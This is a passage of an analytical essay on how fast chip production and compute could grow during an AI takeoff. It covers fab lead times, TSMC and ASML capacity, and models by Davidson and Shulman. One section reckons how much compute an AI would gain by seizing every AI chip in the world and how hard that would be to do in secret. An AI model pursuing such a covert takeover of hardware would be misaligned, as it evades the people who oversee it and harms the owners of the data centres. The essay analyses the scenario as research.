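Improving the manufacturing process takes longer than building more of the same lines. Wei said in July 2026 that it now takes five to seven years to develop a node such as A14, TSMC's next full step after 2 nm, build the capacity for it and ramp up production. Preparing the fabs overlaps with the research. By July 2026, engineers had made test memory chips on A14 with a yield of almost 90%. TSMC plans trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028.

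TSMC works on several nodes at once, so customers don't have to wait five to seven years between them. Its 2 nm process entered volume production in late 2025, and A14 should follow about three years later. A14 chips should run 10% to 15% faster than 2 nm chips on the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. If electricity is the limit, the power saving would allow 33% to 43% more computation. That is a modest gain for three years, but it doesn't include gains from better chip design.

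New machines also take years to reach production lines. ASML has already delivered its next-generation EUV machines, called High-NA, and Intel has accepted one. TSMC plans to start using them in 2030, when Wei expects the technology to be mature and cheap enough for volume production.

### Why chipmakers hesitate to build ahead of demand

Building fabs in advance would shorten the wait for customers, but it is a very large gamble. *Slowing Moore's Law* lists the cost of a fab as about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010. In 2017 the chief executive of the chipmaker GlobalFoundries estimated that a fab able to make 5 nm chips would cost $14 billion to $18 billion. In July 2026 TSMC committed another $100 billion to Arizona for what Wei described as probably "four or more" fabs, including packaging plants, an average of up to $25 billion each.

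On these figures, the cost of a fab has doubled roughly every seven years, without adjusting for inflation. This is slower than "Moore's second law", an old rule of thumb that it doubles every three or four years. But the rising cost has still driven most companies out of advanced chipmaking. The essay cites a 2012 count of 20 manufacturers that could make chips at 130 nm, an old process, and only five that could do so at 22 or 20 nm.

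Companies that overestimate demand can end up with expensive idle buildings. Intel began work around 2011 on Fab 42, which was projected to cost more than $10 billion, and halted it in January 2014 after about $1 billion of construction. In January 2026, an analyst asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, whether demand for AI was real. Wei replied that he was "also very nervous about it" because TSMC had to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, according to the hardware news site 3DTested.

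TSMC discounts its customers' forecasts, because two rivals can both honestly plan to win the same business when only one of them will need the chips. Wei said in July that he believed each customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Discounting protects TSMC from building too much but increases the risk of a shortage. TSMC has shown similar caution by not normally adding capacity to a node once it reached its planned size, though it has made an exception for 3 nm because of AI.

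Reluctance to invest is easier to fix than a shortage of machines. Chipmakers could start building fabs much earlier, without inventing anything, if they were certain of future demand or if governments or customers promised to pay for fabs that went unused. The new fabs would still take years to build and would compete for the same ASML machines.

### What the extra spending has bought

TSMC spent $101 billion on new capacity and equipment from 2023 through 2025, an average of about $34 billion a year. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, roughly 80% to 90% above that average. Analysts expect it to spend about $75 billion in 2027, according to a Bloomberg survey that 张 cites.

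Very little of the money spent in 2026 can have produced chips that year, because new fabs take years to build. But Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC expects its 2026 revenue to grow by about 44% in dollar terms. The increase comes from fabs it paid for earlier, better use of existing machines, and more valuable chips. Revenue is therefore a poor measure of how much more computing power the industry can supply.

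TSMC's mix of products has changed quickly. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, grew from 61% of the company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to 68% in the third. Revenue from this category rose from about $22 billion to $32 billion, while smartphone revenue hardly changed.

ASML's sales show the same problem with using money as a measure. It sold 380 new lithography systems in 2024 and 300 in 2025, but its total sales rose by almost 16% (ASML, 2026). Counting machines is also misleading, because an EUV system costs far more than an older model and can do work that the older model can't.

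In January TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI processors would grow by a little over 50% a year for five years, and in July Wei said it would grow even faster. At 57% a year, revenue would double about every eighteen months. ASML plans to expand at roughly half that rate. AI chip output can grow faster than the supply of machines for a while if chipmakers give AI chips a larger share of production and get more from existing equipment, but neither can continue indefinitely. By October Wei could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026).

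### Two timelines from decision to deployed chips

Suppose a company decides to redesign an AI chip for a production line that already makes the previous version. The company reuses much of the old design, has reserved space on the line, and needs one round of corrections. The durations are illustrative round numbers.

| Step | Months after the decision | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Design and verification | 0–18 | Data-centre construction and reservations for wafers, memory and packaging |
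| Mask making | 18–20 | Preparing tests and software |
| First wafers in the fab | 20–24 | Software development and memory production |
| Testing and correcting the chip | 24–28 | Starting some production wafers early, at the risk of wasting them |
| First production wafers | 28–32 | Later batches, which enter the line continuously |
| Packaging and final testing | 32–34 | Processing of later wafers |
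| Installation in a powered data centre | 34–35 | Packaging of later chips |

The first chips are in use after 35 months, 17 months after the design is finished. If the company starts production at once and the first version works, it avoids the correction and the second pass through the fab. The first chips are then installed after 27 months, nine months after the design is finished. In either case, accumulating a year's output takes another year.

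Now suppose a chipmaker decides to build a new fab for an established process. Construction and installation would take thirty months and the ramp would take eighteen, using the midpoints of Wei's ranges.

| Step | Months after the decision | What can overlap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Site work, building and clean room | 0–15 | Equipment orders, chip design and hiring |
| Installing and qualifying equipment | 15–30 | Mask making, first test wafers at another fab, and data-centre construction |
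| First production wafers | 30–34 | The start of the ramp |
| Packaging and final testing | 34–36 | The ramp, as more machines come into use |
| Installation in a powered data centre | 36–37 | The ramp |
| Fab reaches its full rate of production | 48 | Deployment of earlier chips |
| Chips made at the full rate reach data centres | 55 | Production of later chips |

The first chips arrive after about three years, and production reaches full volume after more than four and a half. A redesign needs 28 months before production starts and the fab needs 30, so the two could be ready at almost the same time. A company that started both at once would lose little time compared with one that built the fab for an old design.

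This assumes the lithography machines arrive on time. If a chipmaker made the decision in October 2026 and could not get its EUV machines until January 2029, installation would begin in month 27 instead of month 15. The first chips would arrive in month 49, even if builders finished the clean room on schedule.

These delays affect when new capacity arrives, but don't limit how much can arrive at once. Ten fabs started on the same day would take no longer to finish than one, provided there were enough builders, staff and machines for all of them. TSMC is now building and equipping around 20 fabs at the same time, up from the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. That is at least a fourfold increase in construction, while the sole supplier of EUV machines plans to expand by about 70% in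 two years.

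## How much of that delay could advanced AI remove?

AI could eliminate most of the time that people now spend thinking about chips. Robots or much larger budgets could also shorten much of the physical work, but not some processes, such as a wafer's trip through the fab. It now takes about 55 months from the decision to build a new fab until chips made at its full rate reach data centres. AI might cut this to 41 months under pessimistic assumptions, or to 14 under optimistic ones.

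### Thinking, labour and waiting

Chip design is mostly thinking and computing, so AI can help most there. Companies already have strong reasons to speed it up. *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) reports that design teams are under pressure to cut validation from years to months, and that a three-month delay can cost billions of dollars. In a personal blog post, *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected*, Chen predicts that many chip projects will soon take only six to nine months, partly because teams can get test chips back in days instead of months. This is hard to reconcile with the most advanced processes, where fabricating the wafers alone takes three or four months.

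In the earlier example of a redesigned chip, design and verification took 18 of the 35 months before the first chips were in use. If AI did that work in one month, the total would fall to 18 months. If AI also got the design right the first time, so that it didn't have to go through the fab again, the total would be about ten months. Nearly all of that would be mask making, wafer processing and packaging.

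Other steps are physical work that more labour or money could speed up. Contractors can put more people on a building site and work at night, and ASML can hire more technicians to assemble machines. This has limits, because workers get in each other's way and some tasks have to happen in order, such as putting the roof on a fab before installing its machines.

The remaining steps involve waiting. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength. Engineers run new equipment for weeks or months, a process called burn-in, to expose faults that only appear with time. They test finished chips for reliability in a similar way. Clearing particles from the air in a clean room also takes time. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026), the air has to be a thousand times cleaner than in a hospital operating theatre.

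Even these waits depend partly on present methods. Wafers spend some of their months in the fab waiting for machines, so a company can speed up a few by delaying others. Engineers can shorten reliability tests by running chips hotter than customers would. It is therefore hard to say exactly how much of the schedule is fixed.

Raising the yield of a new manufacturing process involves all three kinds of work. Engineers study the defects, change machine settings, and wait for more wafers to come out. This work can delay a chip whose design is almost finished. In the early 1990s, Digital Equipment Corporation announced a faster version of one of its processors long before it could make the chip in volume. The design changes were minor, and the whole delay came from getting a new manufacturing process to work.

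### A fab engineer's estimate

The most direct estimate of AI's effect on chip production comes from *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI systems for a Samsung fab in the United States. He imagines that AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed arrives tomorrow. SEMI, an industry association, projects that capacity for advanced chips (7 nm or below) will grow by 14% a year. The engineer estimates that the AI would raise this to 16.8–18.2% over the next two to three years. For chips of all kinds, growth would rise from 7% to 8.4–9.1%.

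This is a small change. After three years, the world would have 59% to 65% more advanced capacity than at the start, instead of 48% more. The doubling time would fall from 5.3 years to a little over four.

His reasons start with ASML. He writes that an EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including setup in a fab, and that customers wait 12 to 18 months for one. AI could take over ASML's planning and design work, but ASML's suppliers would still have to grind optics and expand their own factories. He gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines per quarter in some passages and 65 per year in others. The yearly figure must be right, since ASML sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026.

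He also thinks that engineers can't work out how to raise yields by thought alone. A change at step 50 of processing a wafer might cause a defect at step 350, and nobody has a model that captures all these interactions. Some faults appear only when a fab is processing a thousand wafers a day, and sensors miss others. Leading fabs have historically needed one to two years to get a new process working well. AI could analyse each batch almost immediately, but it would then have to wait for the next one.

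Construction would also remain slow. The engineer estimates that building a fab takes 18 to 38 months, depending on whether it is in Taiwan or the United States, and expects better planning to save only three to six months.

He doesn't think capable humanoid robots would change the result much. Advanced fabs already run automatically, and people mostly maintain and repair the machines. Owners would test robots for months before trusting them with this work, because a robot that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses. Even perfectly reliable robots might raise output by less than 1%, because fewer wafers would be spoiled. The industry is short of technicians, but entry-level courses take only eight to ten weeks, so he expects training people to be quicker than building millions of robots. He considers only robots that work in and on fabs, not a robot workforce that expands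 the whole supply chain.

The engineer is 70% to 80% confident in his analysis of the bottlenecks. He is much less sure what AI will be able to do, and he calls the 20% to 30% increase in the growth rate "ultimately a guess". Companies keep much of the information he would need secret. He used the AI model Claude heavily for research and writing. It supplied many of his sources, which he says he checked. The post on LessWrong carries a notice against work that relies on language models. His account of how fabs work deserves more weight than his growth figures, because he has spent more than three years building AI for fabs.

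He lists several developments that would change his mind:

- AI predicts yields accurately without test wafers.
- ASML goes from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years.
- AI finds a way to make concrete reach full strength in hours.
- AI invents a replacement for EUV lithography that companies can manufacture quickly.
- Someone finds past cases in which automation removed the need for physical trial and error in a complex industry.

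### Why the gain could be larger

The engineer doesn't derive his growth figures from the time savings he describes, and doing so would be difficult. If every new fab opened six months earlier, the industry would get a one-time gain of six months' growth, or about 7% more capacity at 14% a year. After that, it would grow at the old rate unless companies also built more fabs at a time. A lasting increase in growth depends more on how many fabs companies start and how many machines they can get than on how long each project takes.

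His starting point of 14% may also be too low for a takeoff, when demand for chips would be extremely high. Even without the AI he describes, ASML may expand by about 30% a year. If its deliveries kept growing at that pace, the number of installed machines would eventually grow about as fast, well above the 18% he allows for a world with AI. This doesn't refute his account of the bottlenecks, but it suggests ordinary investment could have a larger effect than he expects from AI.

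The period he considers is also short. Most fabs that AI helped plan would still be under construction or ramping up after two or three years, so his estimate is more useful for a takeoff that lasts a year than for one that lasts five or ten.

Another objection is that his AI is fast but not superhuman, whereas AI in a takeoff goes far beyond human ability. Extra speed alone would probably not change his conclusion, since he already allows that AI might do the work of process and yield engineers 100 to 1,000 times faster. But a more intelligent AI might also learn more from each wafer and so need fewer of them. He considers accurate simulation of yields implausible because it would require an almost perfect model of the physics at the nanometre scale. Even a simulation that couldn't replace every test could save many months, though, if it correctly ruled out half of the ideas that engineers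 would otherwise try.

AI could also run more trials at once. Suppose engineers would normally make six changes in sequence and wait three months for wafers after each, for a total of 18 months. If they could instead test many combinations on different wafers and finish in two rounds, they would need only six months. But test wafers take up machines that could be making chips to sell, and parallel trials would do little to reveal faults that appear only at full production volume.

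A replacement for EUV would remove the dependence on ASML, but past experience with new lithography suggests it would take a long time to bring into production. TSMC is waiting until 2030 to use even ASML's High-NA machines, which only improve on EUV. Part of the reason is cost, which might matter less during a takeoff.

Fabs already use some AI, including the image-recognition systems and language models that the engineer builds for Samsung. He works on finding the causes of defects and preventing the loss of large numbers of wafers. This could raise output from existing machines, but he gives no figures for the time or wafers saved, so it is hard to know whether more capable AI would find large savings or only small ones.

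### What crash programmes achieved

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates how fast chip production could grow once governments and companies recognised what AI was worth. The estimate draws on the growth of munitions production in the Second World War, when money was hardly a constraint, as well as the growth of TSMC's revenue and the time it takes to build a fab. Davidson settles on a continuous growth rate of about 22% for chip output, and would be surprised by anything below 10% or above 40%. These figures don't yet include the effect of AI doing the work.

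Davidson's percentages are continuous rates, which are slightly lower than the growth over a full year. The table converts them to make them comparable with the engineer's.

| What grew | Growth over a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Munitions output in most countries Davidson examined | 22–57% | 1.5–3.5 years |
| Munitions output in the United States, at its fastest | 123% | 10 months |
| US spending on space research, 1954–1966 | 43% | 1.9 years |
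| Chip output, Davidson's central estimate before AI automation | 25% | 3.2 years |
| Chip output, Davidson's plausible range before AI automation | 11–49% | 1.7–6.9 years |
| Advanced chip capacity, SEMI's projection | 14% | 5.3 years |
| Advanced chip capacity with AI, the Samsung engineer's guess | 17–18% | 4.1–4.5 years |

The American figure is large, but Davidson points out that munitions started as a much smaller share of the US economy. Much of the wartime increase also came from converting existing factories. Car plants could switch to making tanks, but no other kind of factory can easily switch to making 3 nm chips. He also thinks the chip supply chain is probably much more complicated, so he gives more weight to the lower part of the wartime range.

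Build times for Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the war, measure the speedup more directly than growth in output does. The first ship took about eight months to build, and the average later fell to about six weeks. Shipyards achieved this with prefabricated sections, welding and practice on thousands of nearly identical ships, which suggests that a company building many copies of one fab could save a lot of time too. But a fab, unlike a ship, also needs months of trial production after it is built.

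Research can also expand quickly in an emergency. The number of papers about COVID-19 grew almost a hundredfold between January and June 2020. Davidson doubts that the newcomers contributed nearly as much as experienced specialists. An AI that had already learned chipmaking could be copied with its expertise intact, although the copies would still compete for the same test wafers.

A crash programme that buys far more compute than an ordinary project could also wait longer for it, because larger orders require new construction. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that an AI company spending up to $1 billion on processors waits about half a year for them. A $3 billion investment requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years, and an investment of around $30 billion requires a significant upgrade to a fab, which takes about two years.

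### The hardware delay in Davidson's model

In Davidson's takeoff model, research increases the amount of calculation a dollar's worth of chips can do, and investment increases the number of chips. The model represents the world's stock of chips separately from each year's production, so a better design does not improve the chips already in data centres.

The model also includes a "hardware adoption delay", the number of years between a chip design and its commercial release. Davidson's best guess is one year, an average over improvements that do and don't need new fabs. He suggests no delay as an aggressive assumption, for designs that existing production lines can print almost at once, and 2.5 years as a conservative one, for designs that need a new fab.

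A year is reasonable for a redesign on an existing production line, but too short for anything that needs a new fab. A new fab takes about three years to deliver its first chips, slightly longer than even the conservative figure of 2.5 years.

After a new chip is released, it would take further months or years of production before such chips made up a significant fraction of the world's computing power, Davidson said in reply to a reader's questions. The time depends on how much better the new chips are. Elsewhere in the report, Davidson treats the existing stock as equal to two years of production. At that ratio, if the whole industry switched to the new design, chips twice as powerful as the old ones would take a year to add as much computing power as the old stock provides. Chips ten times as powerful would take about ten weeks.

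The same reader asked whether the delay might be much longer if ASML and other equipment makers first had to build factories of their own. Davidson agreed that it might, and that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware. The length of the delay is an input to his model, so the model doesn't show that hardware could improve quickly.

Davidson expects a much larger increase in chip production from AI than the Samsung engineer does. In a simplified version of the model without certain bottlenecks, automating all cognitive work adds about 50 percentage points to the continuous growth rate of chip output, if effective compute is growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year. Adding the 22% from human investment gives 72%, which would double output in just under a year.

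The gap comes largely from how each of them treats physical equipment. In Davidson's simplified version, economic output is

Y = K^0.5 × C^0.5

where K is physical capital, such as buildings and machines, and C is the effective compute that does the cognitive work. If C doubles and K stays the same, output rises by 41%. If C increases a hundredfold, output rises tenfold, even though nobody has built another machine. This can't be right for a fab whose lithography machines already run day and night. Davidson's version with bottlenecks is more restrictive. With a fixed amount of capital and fixed technology, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise the output of the whole economy only about fourfold.

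Davidson's assumption is cautious in another respect. He lets chip production speed up only as much as the rest of the economy, although AI would probably concentrate on making chips during a takeoff. The engineer describes two or three years in which most of the equipment stays the same. Davidson's formula is better suited to a longer period, in which new equipment has time to arrive.

### A ceiling on the speed-up

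If part of a project can't be shortened, there is a limit to how much faster anyone can finish it:

maximum speed-up = total time ÷ time that cannot be shortened

If 5 months of a 20-month project can't be shortened, AI can make the project at most four times as fast, even if it does everything else instantly. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law when they apply it to programs that run on several processors.

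The next table applies it to the fab schedule from the previous section. The pessimistic column assumes that AI improves planning and analysis but leaves building methods and test procedures mostly unchanged. Construction is four months shorter, which is within the engineer's range, and raising yields still takes a year. The optimistic column assumes prefabricated buildings, round-the-clock work, shorter queues for wafers, and enough parallel trials to fix the yield in two rounds of two months each. All of these minimum times are guesses.

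| Step | Months at present | Pessimistic minimum | Optimistic minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site work, building and clean room | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Installing and qualifying equipment | 15 | 11 | 3 |
| Ramp to full production | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| Processing wafers at the full rate | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Packaging and final testing | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Installation in a data centre | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **55** | **41** | **14** |
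| **Maximum speed-up** | | **1.3 times** | **3.9 times** |

The time until the first chips are in use, which excludes the ramp, would fall from 37 months to 29 in the pessimistic case and 10 in the optimistic one.

The amount of labour needed doesn't rule out constructing a fab building in three months. Intel expected Fab 42 to take 10.5 million hours of work. About 14,600 people could do that in ninety days if each worked eight hours a day, with roughly 4,900 on site during each of three daily shifts. Getting the materials there in the right order would probably be harder than finding the workers.

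The ceiling assumes that AI does all the other work instantly. If AI did that work ten times as fast as now, the pessimistic total would be 42 months instead of 41, and the optimistic total would be 18 months instead of 14. If the pessimistic assumptions are right, making AI even faster would therefore help very little, and shortening the fixed steps would help much more.

Slow machine deliveries could lengthen the optimistic schedule. If a company ordered its EUV machines on the day it decided to build and they took 12 to 18 months to arrive, the fab would stand empty for most of a year or longer. The total would be 23 to 29 months, and the speed-up would be only about twofold. The company could order the machines earlier, or ASML could cut its delivery time to the four or five months that assembly takes. A five-month wait would bring the total to 16 months, but ASML can't deliver that quickly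 to every customer while demand exceeds its supply.

If someone decided to build a fab at the start of a takeoff, it would deliver its first chips ten months later, even on the optimistic schedule. It would contribute nothing to a takeoff that lasted weeks and very little to one that lasted a year. In a takeoff of four years or more, the fab could reach full production in time even on the pessimistic schedule, provided its machines were delivered.

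## How far could a takeoff go on existing chips and factories?

A takeoff shorter than a year would have to run almost entirely on chips that already exist or are in production. If one leading developer took over every AI chip in the world, it would have roughly ten times its previous compute. New chip designs made on existing production lines could add more, but they would take most of a year to arrive. Software has far more room to improve and might drive a fast takeoff without any new hardware. Researchers disagree about whether software progress would speed up or fizzle out once AI did the research.

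### A sudden gain in computers

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky gave two reasons why suddenly gaining more computers could get the stalled AI improving again. He guessed that the AI would run ten times faster, so its fifty years of planned changes would take five. Each later improvement to its code would also run on 10,000 times as many processors, so it would do more to speed up the next one. He compared this to a pile of uranium, which sustains a chain reaction only if it is large enough. In a smaller pile, most neutrons escape before they split another atom, and the reaction dies out.

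He didn't think more computers would help every program. Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge as logical rules, would not frighten him even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. He argued from biology that a better-designed system would gain more. The brains of human ancestors grew about fivefold over five million years, whereas an AI might spread to 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. But, as he acknowledged, evolution also improved the brain's "software" over that time, so it is hard to say how much of the gain in intelligence came from size.

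Another contribution to the same debate, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (Shulman, 2008), describes the process with a simple equation. Shulman was writing about brain emulations, like the simulated engineers in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, but the equation works equally well for AI researchers. Let s be the number of researcher-years spent so far on improving the software, h the amount of hardware, and e the number of researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Then

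ds/dt = h × e(s)

The amount of hardware (h) times the efficiency of the software gives the number of AI researchers at work, which determines how quickly researcher-years accumulate. As they accumulate, the software improves, so the same hardware runs more researchers. Shulman treats h as fixed in the short run.

If efficiency rises in proportion to the research done so far and doubles every year, a one-time tenfold increase in hardware would make it double about every five weeks, a roughly thousandfold improvement within a year. This is why Shulman thought that a large share of the world's existing hardware could set off an intelligence explosion.

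However, the equation doesn't fully support the comparison with uranium. Ten times the hardware makes progress ten times as fast, but the curve keeps its shape. If research becomes harder so quickly that progress slows down, it will still slow down on the larger computer. Extra chips could have something like a critical-mass effect if humans were still doing most of the research. If 1,000 people work alongside the equivalent of 100 AI researchers, ten times as many chips will less than double the workforce, but if they work alongside the equivalent of 10,000 AI researchers, it will grow about ninefold.

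Shulman suggested several ways to get the hardware. A government could give the project a large share of the country's server farms. A private project could sell music, games and books made by its emulations, or secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled enough computers. Hanson had expected sales of emulated labour to grow slowly, because regulators and customers would need months or years to adjust.

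### How much of that gain is left

Leading AI developers already use a large share of the world's AI chips, so they have much less to gain from the rest than an AI that starts on a thousand processors. Epoch AI counts chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations by that of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

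Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many the five largest developers were using in December 2025. The last two columns compare those estimates with a world stock of 16 million.

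| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (90% confidence interval) | Share of the world's running AI compute | Gain from having all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 11% | 9 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 10% | 10 times |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 7% | 13 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 6% | 16 times |
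| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4% | 26 times |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% | 2.6 times |

OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. If it stopped serving them and took over every other AI chip in the world, its research compute would rise about eighteenfold, with a factor of two from the first step and about nine from the second. This is far less than Yudkowsky's 10,000-fold increase. It is also not much more than OpenAI gains by ordinary growth. The company quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, and at that pace a ninefold increase takes about nineteen months.

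The effect of a ninefold gain on the speed of research is very uncertain. In Shulman's model, research would go nine times as fast. Yudkowsky guessed that 10,000 times as much compute would make research ten times as fast. If the same relationship holds at every scale, a ninefold gain would make research only about 1.7 times as fast.

These figures describe the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled that year, and at that rate it would have more than doubled again by October 2026. But how much a developer could multiply its compute through a takeover depends on its share of the world's stock, not the size of that stock, and the leaders' shares are probably rising. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach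 about 80% within five. Taking everyone else's chips would then give them only 25% more compute.

An AI could not easily collect the rest in secret. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The AI would therefore have to take over data centres whose owners and customers would soon notice. The same concentration might help a government, because it could give orders to a handful of companies, some of which it already regulates.

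Renting more chips is simpler but has become harder. Someone who wants millions of chips is less able to buy as much as they can afford at a fixed price, which is how a commenter on a later LessWrong repost of Shulman's essay described cloud computing. The commenter thought it obvious that emulations would run there. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly through long-term contracts, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes, so much of the supply is already taken. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026. Large transfers still happen, though. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has a quarter as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

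### Better designs on the same production lines

Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm. The estimate covers new manufacturing processes as well as new designs, so existing production lines could deliver only part of the improvement.

Two generations of Nvidia chips give an idea of how large that part might be. The H100 and its successor, the B200, both use versions of TSMC's 4 nm process. The B200 can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit calculations a second, compared with about 2,000 trillion for the H100, so it is roughly 2.3 times as fast. But the B200 has two large pieces of silicon instead of one, so the gain for the same area of silicon is only about 15%. The B200 also uses around 1,000 watts, compared with around 700 for the H100, so the gain for the same electricity is about 60%.

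Which of these figures matters most for a takeoff depends on what is scarce. If TSMC's wafers are the main bottleneck, as its managers said in January 2026, a chip that uses twice as much silicon doesn't help much. The B200 can also calculate with 4-bit numbers at about twice its 8-bit speed, which helps any AI system that works well at that precision. This gain came from matching the chip to the software.

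AI could probably take this kind of matching further. A chip that runs only one type of model can leave out circuits that other programs need. But the chips would arrive at least nine months after designers finished the design, so they would have to guess which type of model would still be in use. During a takeoff, AI might replace its own software several times in those months, so a very specialised chip could be obsolete before anyone installed it.

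AI has already made small improvements to chip designs. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly uses language models to propose changes to code and keeps the ones that test well. It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the simpler version in the design of a future AI chip. AlphaEvolve's gains in software were easier to measure. A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources, and a faster routine cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. Experts had already optimised these systems, and AI has become much more capable since. But these gains don't come close to showing that AI can find a tenfold improvement on a fixed manufacturing process.

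Even a very good design would take time to matter. If the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025 to 16 million H100-equivalents, companies installed about 11 million that year. Suppose fabs process the same number of wafers the next year. With the old design, the stock would grow to about 27 million. A design twice as good would bring it to 37 million, about 40% more than the old design would. A design ten times as good would bring it to about 123 million, nearly eight times the starting stock. This would take 21 months, including the nine months before the first chips arrive. New designs could therefore produce a large hardware gain without new fabs in a takeoff of two years or more, if a tenfold improvement is possible.

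Forethought estimates a roughly 65% chance that research on chip technology could sustain its own acceleration if AI did all of it. In the past, each doubling of the resources spent on hardware research yielded roughly five doublings in the amount of computation a dollar buys. But much of that progress came from new process nodes, so we shouldn't expect the same returns from research that only changes chip designs.

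### When software progress would accelerate

Software improvements need no factory, and a developer can copy them to all of its chips at once. Whether the improvements would come faster and faster depends on how quickly research gets harder. Progress accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, and slows down if efficiency less than doubles.

Shulman's equation explains why. Suppose the number of AI researchers that a chip can run is proportional to s^r, where s is the total research done so far and r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time s doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before, so the doublings speed up if r is greater than 1 and slow down if r is less than 1.

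Forethought cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that r is about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Epoch AI's estimates for several areas of AI run from 0.8 to 3.5. The table shows what these values would mean if the first doubling took three months, an arbitrary choice. All the times are proportional to the length of the first doubling, so they would be a third as long if it took one month.

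| Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for the tenth doubling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | More than 4,000 years | About 2,900 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times | 6 years | 14 months |
| 1.0 | The same | 30 months | 3 months |
| 1.2 | 0.9 times | 19 months | 1 month |
| 3.6 | 0.6 times | 8 months | 1 day |

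Davidson and Houlden's range is wide enough to include both an explosion and an almost complete halt. Their central estimate is just above the dividing line, which is consistent with Forethought's roughly even odds on acceleration. Even if progress accelerates, large gains could take more than a year. At r = 1.2, a thousandfold gain takes nineteen months in this example, compared with the three years or so that effective compute has recently taken to grow that much. A takeoff lasting only weeks would require either much higher returns or a very short first doubling, which could happen if, for example, an enormous number of AI researchers started work at once.

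The table leaves out the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model, though this delay should shrink as algorithms improve. Refinements after the main training are quicker. Epoch AI found that some of them improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in compute would, and Forethought thinks AI could test some of them in a day.

Forethought guesses that software efficiency could rise by a factor of about a trillion before it reaches physical limits. A factor of about 100,000 would come from matching the efficiency with which a human brain learns, so the brain shows that this much is possible in principle. This assumes that developers need 10^29 calculations to train the first AI as capable as a top human expert, about 100,000 times as many as a brain uses to learn. The remaining factor of ten million would require software that learns more efficiently than a brain, which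 is far more speculative. But even matching the brain would be a gain about 10,000 times as large as the one OpenAI would get from taking over every other AI chip.

Past gains have been smaller, though still large. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a language model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People found nearly all of these improvements. When METR, which measures what AI systems can do, gave six AI models the same task and let them spend up to $10,000, they made only small contributions. However, they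 started from a record set in March 2026, when contestants had already found the easier improvements.

### An estimate from September 2026

Forethought asks what would happen once AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, instead tried to measure whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate while AI does only part of it. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without more human researchers, more chips or any other outside input. Their condition is

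(return to research) × (gain in research effort from better AI) × (gain in AI ability from better algorithms) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the resources spent on research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A regression of scores on training compute gives about 6.5 for the last term, so doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points.

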